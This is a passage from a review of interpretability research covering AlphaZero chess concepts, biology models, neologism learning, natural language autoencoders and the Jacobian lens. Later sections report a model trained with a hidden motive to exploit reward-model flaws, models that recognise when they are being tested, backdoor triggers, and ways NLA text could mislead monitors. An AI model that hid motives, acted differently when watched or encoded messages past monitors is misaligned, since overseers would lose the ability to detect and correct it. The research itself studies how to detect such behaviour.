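| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the grandmasters went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

One concept combined quiet improvements to White's position with an unusual sacrifice later. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further along the same diagonal, to provoke Black into advancing a pawn, and only then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The advance weakened Black's king enough that, in one continuation, White could give up a queen for a knight and a bishop. The sacrifice would lose without that weakness. After seeing AlphaZero's analysis, the grandmaster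 called the bishop move "clever".

In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero's plan included advancing a pawn in front of its own king, which the grandmaster called "not natural". The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for the concept before study and two of four afterwards. Players called other ideas "something new" and "hard to spot".

These comments suggest the ideas surprised very strong players, which is better evidence of novelty than the comparison of games. But each idea may have been a new combination of familiar ones. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that people already knew the separate strategies in this example, and that it isn't clear what unites the two puzzles. They also suggest a truly new concept might need a new word.

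### Other explanations for the improvement

The sample is very small, and Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. They report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because eight gains, three ties and two losses with that average imply a standard error of at least about 0.3. Even then, the gain would be more than two standard errors above zero. The evidence is weaker if we count only the direction of each change. Scores rose on eight of the ten concepts where they changed, and ten tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly about 11% of the time. The 13 results also come from only four people, so they aren't independent.

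The study had no control group. Between the first and last puzzles, the players learned what kind of puzzle to expect and what kind of move AlphaZero prefers. One grandmaster sacrificed a piece to attack where AlphaZero made a quiet pawn move, and said on seeing the answer, "Wow, it's a completely positional play." A player who concluded that quiet moves are often right could do better on the final puzzles without learning any particular concept. Schut and colleagues recognise this possibility but argue that players at this level already search for non-obvious ideas. That may reduce the effect, but there is no way to tell by how much without a control group. The final puzzles may also have been easier by chance, since the researchers divided the puzzles at random and there were only about four per concept.

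The network experiment had a control group of students that trained on random positions. The grandmaster study could have included a similar control by showing some players AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions before the final test. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes a demanding standard for machine teaching, in which the lesson must improve people's performance beyond what they could achieve on their own. The chess study doesn't meet that standard because it compared players only with their own earlier scores.

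Even a real improvement wouldn't show that a player had learned AlphaZero's concept. The player might have learned to look for quiet moves that provoke a weakness, which could solve many of the same puzzles even though AlphaZero's concept has different boundaries. To tell the two apart, researchers would need positions that fit one but not the other, just as testing the bird probe required penguins. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes a more direct test, in which a person predicts how strongly a machine concept applies to new examples. A grandmaster could predict whether the concept vector would score an unfamiliar position high or low, which would test knowledge of the concept separately from skill at finding moves.

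The scoring could also miss a concept that a player had learned. Some players mentioned AlphaZero's move in their final comments but chose another. In one drawn position, AlphaZero forced the draw immediately. A grandmaster understood the move but rejected it, saying that other moves would keep the draw safe while giving a human opponent chances to go wrong. AlphaZero had no reason to prefer those moves because it trained against an equally strong opponent.

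Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish concepts people already understand from concepts people could understand with the right explanation, and are optimistic that AI concepts fall into the second group. The chess results partly support this view, but they can't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn, because the researchers had already discarded concepts they couldn't teach to a network. Even among the concepts that passed the filters, there was one that a grandmaster didn't seem to learn, which involved valuing space and active pieces above material. The player found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle before studying the concept but missed it in another puzzle afterwards.

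### Unfamiliar concepts in scientific models

In chess, AlphaZero's victories are good evidence that its ideas work. A biological model may make accurate predictions by relying on an accidental pattern in its data, so a concept found inside it also needs testing in the real world. *From Observation to Insight* (2026) makes this point and reports mixed results. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) recovered concepts that biologists already had, such as binding sites, from protein models. But models of single cells don't yet outperform simpler methods at predicting how cells respond to experimental changes, so their internal concepts may reveal little about how genes control one another.

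In January 2026, the interpretability company Goodfire reported a possible discovery about Alzheimer's disease. *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* examines Pleiades, a model from the company Prima Mente that can help detect the disease from fragments of DNA in blood. Goodfire trained an SAE on the model's activations and found that nine latents accounted for most of the detection performance. All nine were strongly correlated with the length of the DNA fragments. The researchers had expected methylation, a chemical modification of DNA, to matter most.

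They then checked the idea outside the model. They built a simple statistical classifier based only on fragment lengths, using data from 81 people, and tested it on 25 people from a separate study. Its AUROC was 0.78, compared with 0.55 for a similar classifier based on methylation. The 95% confidence intervals were wide because the test included so few people (0.56 to 0.95 for fragment length and 0.29 to 0.79 for methylation), so it is too early to conclude that fragment length is the better marker. A classifier that combined fragment length with other measures scored 0.51 on data from people with Parkinson's disease, which suggests that it wasn't detecting brain disease in general.

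This is some confirmation that fragment length carries information about Alzheimer's, but Goodfire acknowledges that the pattern might come from how the samples were collected. Establishing a biological cause would take laboratory experiments, and tests on larger groups of patients were still under way. In *Life Sciences*, Goodfire calls the result the first major natural-science finding from reverse-engineering a foundation model, which seems premature after a test on 25 people.

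Fragment length is also a familiar concept, since cancer researchers already study it, but its connection to Alzheimer's may be new. Because the concept was familiar, the finding was easy to express as a simple classifier, whereas the chess concepts still have no adequate description in words.

The Picower Institute at MIT reports that another model, FINGERS-7B, has identified new markers of Alzheimer's at a stage that can come a decade or more before memory symptoms. As with fragment length, a new marker doesn't have to involve a new concept. Goodfire is also working with the Mayo Clinic to look inside genome models for biological relationships that people don't yet understand. This is closer to what Schut and colleagues attempted in chess.

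## New words and plain-language readouts for machine concepts

The chess concepts that Schut and colleagues found in AlphaZero have no names, so the grandmasters had to learn them from examples. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue more generally that humans and machines need new shared words because their concepts differ. Some of these words would name machine concepts that people want to learn, and others would name precise human concepts that people want to teach a model.

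A new word needs a level of abstraction that is precise enough to convey something and general enough to use again. People coined "doomscrolling" for the habit of reading bad news on a phone for hours. A word for one evening of it would be too specific to reuse, and "phone use" doesn't convey the bad news or the hours spent reading it.

The main reason to coin a word for a machine concept is that researchers can tie the word to examples first and describe the concept later. To describe a concept in existing words, someone must already know where its boundary runs, and a researcher studying a machine concept doesn't know that yet. When the boundary is known, existing words may be enough, and a new one may only save time. People could describe doomscrolling in a sentence, for example, before anyone coined the word. But if the description takes a page, it is too unwieldy to use inside other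 thoughts, and a new word is still useful.

### Teaching a model a new word

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested whether this works. A language model stores an embedding, a list of numbers, for every word or part of a word in its vocabulary. The researchers added an embedding for a new word, such as "blick". They initialized it with the numbers for an ordinary word, such as "accurate", and froze everything else in the model.

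They then add a request to several hundred ordinary questions, such as "How do I get promoted? Give me a blick answer." Each question comes with one answer that displays the concept and one that doesn't. Training adjusts the numbers for "blick" to make the first answer more likely and the second less likely. Since nothing else in the model changes, any new behaviour must come from those numbers.

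Next, they ask the model for synonyms of "blick" or for a description of blick answers. The model could make something up, so they replace "blick" in the request with its reply and check whether the answers change in the same way. They call this plug-in evaluation.

They tried it on Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, with seven concepts. In the table, 0% means the answers were no different from the default, and 100% means they matched the training examples. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger model, wrote each long description by summarising Gemma's replies to twelve questions.

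| Concept | New word | Long description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |

Gemma was given only examples of each concept, never a description, yet it was surprisingly able to describe the concepts. For instance, it called wrong answers "a digital shrug" that lacked coherent content. This ability may not explain all the descriptions, though. For the word "like", the researchers suspect that Gemini detected how often Gemma used it in its replies.

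The descriptions averaged 83%, compared with 92% for the new words, which partly supports the objection that existing words are enough. But the researchers had produced the training answers by asking a model for things like flattery, so people already had words for all seven concepts. A fairer test would use a concept that nobody can describe.

One of their later experiments comes closer. They trained a word for answers to which Gemini assigns a higher probability than a reference answer, alongside words for "short" and "containing numbers". Prompts with the new word produced such answers 67% of the time, compared with 28% for prompts with five examples instead. So people could ask for the concept, but they still didn't know what those answers had in common.

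### Machine-only synonyms

Gemma's synonyms for the one-sentence concept included "lack". When the researchers asked Gemma for "a lack answer", its average answer fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Its recipe for tiramisu listed mascarpone, coffee and ladyfingers, then ended with "Repeat." The same request reduced Gemini 2.5 Flash's median answer from 37 sentences to 4, although Gemini had never been given the new word. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms because they have a similar effect on the model but seem unrelated to a human reader.

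Some of the other odd synonyms may reflect what remained of the word each embedding started from. The embedding for short answers started as a copy of "accurate", and Gemma's synonyms for it were "exact", "precise", "accurate" and "identical". The one for flattery started as "single", and its synonyms included "unmatched" and "unique". Asking for an "accurate" answer also closed 27% of the gap for short answers, even though the researchers had chosen it as a neutral word, so almost any request of this form might shorten answers somewhat. A comparison with random adjectives would help to settle this.

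That doesn't explain "lack" very well, since the fall in length was much larger. Still, a person asked for "a lack answer" might also guess that something should be missing. Someone would have to test the synonym on people to show that it works only on machines.

### Turning activations into text

If a single word can affect a model in ways people wouldn't expect from its meaning, a whole passage might too. This matters for natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which translate activations into ordinary English and then rebuild the activations from that text. A sparse autoencoder also rebuilds activations from a simpler code, but its code is a list of feature strengths that people have to label afterwards.

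Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained NLAs for three of Anthropic's Claude models. Each NLA has two parts, both adapted from the model under study. The verbalizer takes an activation in place of one word of its prompt and writes four or five snippets of text about it. The reconstructor reads only the text and outputs an activation. Training rewards the verbalizer when the reconstruction is close to the original, while also teaching the reconstructor to get closer. The score is the fraction of variance explained:

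FVE = 1 − (mean squared error of the reconstruction) / (mean squared error of guessing the average activation)

This formula doesn't require the text to be readable, and in some early runs the text became garbled while the score kept rising. The researchers therefore first train both parts on summaries that another Claude model wrote, then penalise the verbalizer when its text differs too much from that style. The first stage gives a score of about 0.3 to 0.4, and further training raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

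The prompt for the summaries tells Claude to focus on what a language model reading the text must be "thinking about", so the verbalizer learns early on to write as if it were reporting thoughts, whether or not the activation contains them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

### Checking the text against the model

The researchers checked some of the NLA's text by editing it. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 completes the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". The NLA's text for the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "carrots" to "cheese" in that text, ran the old and new versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the results to the model's activation. About half the time, the model then rhymed with "mouse" or "house" instead.

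This could have worked just by making the word "mouse" more likely, but another test makes that less plausible. A user asked the model for an odd number while the system prompt offered a reward for even ones, and the model almost always gave an even number. When the researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the NLA's text and applied the difference in the same way, the model gave odd numbers more often. A random change to the activation had a smaller effect.

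Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, accept that the state is causally connected to the model's choice but point out that it could still be described as a belief about the reward, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards a particular output.

A similar doubt applies to evaluation awareness, where a model represents that someone is testing it. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that NLA text showed signs of this in 16% of cases on a test of destructive coding and 26% on a standard programming benchmark, but in under 1% of real conversations. On the destructive coding test, the model hadn't mentioned any suspicion. Making the tests more realistic tended to lower the rate, and pushing the activations towards or away from awareness raised or lowered it as expected.

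Šekrst and Geld note that all of this would also happen if the state represented artificial-looking prompts or benchmark formatting. A bird probe whose data included no penguins has the same problem. Examples of real users pasting in questions formatted like a benchmark would help separate the two concepts.

The auditing results are stronger evidence that NLAs are useful. The researchers gave an AI auditor a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive to exploit known flaws in the models that score answers during training. The motive showed up in odd habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes. Without access to the training data, the auditor found the motive 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one. Sparse autoencoders revealed the chocolate habit but not the motive behind it. NLAs didn't reveal significantly more of the habits, but they helped the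 auditor connect a habit to its cause.

The text also depended on which layer the NLA was trained on. An NLA trained on a layer just before the middle of the network produced text about flaws in scoring models, while one trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the network produced text about particular habits but not the motive.

### Invented details

NLA text often contains false details. In the couplet example, it included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about broad themes were more reliable than specific ones, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred across neighbouring positions in the text. They therefore read NLA text for themes and try to confirm what they find by other methods. During training, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat while the writing got steadily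 worse.

In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured confabulation in four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. The source text contradicted or failed to support between 76% and 93% of the NLAs' claims. Yet a language model that read only the NLA text could pick the source's true continuation from ten options at least 96% of the time. When Lek and colleagues trained their own NLAs, false or unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved.

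An NLA's text can be useful for reconstruction even when its details are wrong. In one example from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the source gave a singer's stage name and real name. The NLA's text correctly referred to someone's real name but supplied several invented ones. These false names still help the reconstructor because they indicate that the activation has to do with a person's real name. The researchers found the same pattern when they deleted claims one at a time. Deleting true claims hurt reconstruction most, but deleting false claims on a related subject hurt it more than deleting unrelated ones.

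The 76% to 93% figure probably overstates how often the claims are wrong about the model itself. A correct claim about what the model will write next may have no support in the source, and the judges would count it as unsupported.

The reconstruction score can also fail to reward a true statement. Suppose activations can point up, down, left or right with equal probability, and the text says only that this one is horizontal. That rules out half the possibilities, but left and right average to zero, so the reconstructor's best single guess is no better than it would be without the text. Lek and colleagues therefore train the reconstructor to model the range of activations that fit the text instead of guessing just one. In three models, this kept most of the gain in useful information while limiting the growth in unsupported claims.

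In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) introduced extensions that reduce false claims and let NLAs use several layers and positions at once. They found that every measure improves early in training, but long training can make NLAs worse at some auditing tasks.

### Whether the text means the same to a reader

Šekrst and Geld argue that a good reconstruction shows only that the text identifies the activation, just as a number plate identifies a car in a database without describing it. Denamganaï proves a version of this in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). Suppose an NLA describes activations perfectly, and we swap the words "honest" and "deceptive" wherever they appear in its text. If the reconstructor swaps them back before it starts, every reconstruction score stays the same, but a human reader now gets every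 judgment of honesty backwards.

To test for private codes, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues shuffled the snippets, paraphrased them and translated them into French. The scores fell only slightly, which is good evidence against a code hidden in the order or choice of words. These tests wouldn't reveal a consistent swap, though, because a faithful French translation would preserve the mistake. A swap of such common words seems unlikely after training on ordinary summaries, but the risk is greater for concepts that people can't check against the source.

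Denamganaï looked for private conventions by giving one NLA's text to another NLA's reconstructor. For a Qwen model, the outside reconstructor distinguished true accounts from false ones as well as the original partner did. For a Gemma model, the original partner did better on one version of the test, which suggests that this pair had developed some private conventions.

In a more worrying experiment, cited by Denamganaï, Zhang and Turner started training an NLA on implausible descriptions. It reached nearly the same reconstruction score as an ordinary NLA, although about a tenth as many of its claims were plausible. Readable and sensible text therefore depends heavily on how training begins. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) also describes reconstructions that depend on a claim's wording even though the claim is false.

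To measure what a reader can learn from an NLA's text, Denamganaï had a language model write short true accounts of each conversation and edit each one into up to eight false versions that differed in one or two claims. A second language model, the judge, then read the NLA's text and chose the account that fitted best. Some false accounts can be spotted without any evidence, so Denamganaï also ran the test with text from the wrong conversation. For Qwen, the score rose from 0.563 with the wrong text to 0.615 with the right text, a gain of 12% of the possible improvement to a perfect score of 1. For Gemma, the gain was about 25%. The same judge achieved 92% to 100% when it read the conversation itself. NLA text did much better at identifying which conversation an activation came from, with a score of 0.857 for Qwen.

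Some of the missing detail may never have been in the activation, since a general-purpose probe that read the activation directly also did badly. But that doesn't explain the NLA's failure in another of Denamganaï's tests. A linear probe could detect from the activation whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer to a multiple-choice question, but the NLA text never mentioned the hint. This is the kind of fact an auditor would most want to learn from an NLA, because the conversation doesn't reveal it.

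These models were fairly small, with 7 and 12 billion parameters, and the test used one activation near the end of each conversation. The auditing game shows that an NLA can sometimes reveal a hidden motive, but it would be much riskier to conclude that a model has no hidden motive because the NLA doesn't mention one.

Some content may not fit into sentences. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a model with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. The model may be unable to describe the trigger even when other methods can detect it in the activations. They also note that NLAs can't show the geometry of a representation, such as the curve along which a model counts characters. NLAs leave between 20% and 40% of the variance unexplained, and nobody knows how much of that is noise, the result of imperfect training, or content that words can't describe.

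### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, another team at Anthropic, including Gurnee, introduced the Jacobian lens, a readout that uses no trained translator. The lens, described in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, measures which words an activation tends to make the model say, immediately or later.

The researchers calculate how a tiny change to an activation would change the model's final layer at that position and every later one. These effects form a table called a Jacobian. They average the tables over many positions in 1,000 prompts:

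J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

Here h is an activation in the chosen layer and h_final is one in the final layer. To read an activation, the method multiplies it by J and then applies the model's usual last step, which turns a final-layer activation into a score for each token (a word or part of a word). The result is a list of tokens ranked by score.

Averaging a direction's effects over many prompts mostly removes those that depend on one context. Suppose a prompt tells the model to answer "yes" if it sees a cat. Strengthening the cat direction makes "yes" more likely in that prompt, but not in most others. Averaged over 1,000 prompts, the effect on "yes" nearly disappears. The effect on "cat" remains, because the word becomes more likely whenever cats are worth mentioning.

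The lens can pick up words that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told to work out 3² − 2 while copying an unrelated sentence, the lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven". At the end of a 40-character line, the lens showed "forty" and nearby numbers such as 39 and 41, as one might expect if the model stores the count on a smooth curve. In a model with a motive like the one in the auditing game, the lens showed "reward" and "bias".

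Each token in the vocabulary has its own direction in the lens. The researchers use the term "J-space" for the activations that can be built from a small number of these directions, usually no more than 25. The J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variance in the model's activations.

To measure how much of a concept lies in the J-space, researchers gave the model a "Tell me about" prompt for that concept, recorded the activation just before the answer and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They then found the combination of up to 16 word directions that best matched the result. Across concepts and layers, this combination accounted for a median of only 6% to 7% of the variance.

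That small part matters for what the model can report. The researchers told the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Before it answered, they replaced its choice with another, for example replacing soccer with rugby. When they swapped only the J-space parts of the two concepts, the new item was among the model's five most likely answers 59% of the time. When they swapped only the remainders, this happened 5% of the time, and never when they also stopped the new concept from re-entering the J-space in later layers. However, they had scaled both parts to the same size. In a real activation, the J-space part is only about a quarter as long as the remainder, so the experiment shows that its direction is special but not how strong its effect normally is.

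The 6% to 7% figure means that most of the activation pattern for a concept doesn't directly push the model towards saying particular words. That doesn't put 93% of the concept beyond words, because variance measures the size of a pattern rather than how much it means, and a small part of the pattern can be enough to identify a concept completely. The remainder could include information about grammar, facts about the concept that the model would need several sentences to state, or concepts whose names take more than one token, which the basic lens can't read. The researchers describe extensions for longer names, and *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) develops a separate method for them.

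NLAs give another reason for caution. They recover 60% to 80% of the variance from a passage of text, far more than the J-space contains. The two figures come from different measurements and mostly different models, so they aren't directly comparable. Still, much of what lies outside the J-space seems predictable from text. But a reconstructor may infer it from the passage's subject, even if no sentence describes it.

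The lens only ranks tokens, so its output can't contain a made-up account of who did what. But the ranking also doesn't show how the words are connected, so a reader who sees "reward" and "bias" has to guess.

A word's absence from the lens is especially easy to misread. In one experiment, the model read a passage about past events after one of two questions. When the question was about the timing of the events, "past" appeared in the lens during the passage. When the question was only about the next word, "past" never appeared, even though the model still continued in the past tense. The model was using a concept that it could name when asked, but someone who searched the lens for "past" would have concluded that the concept was absent.
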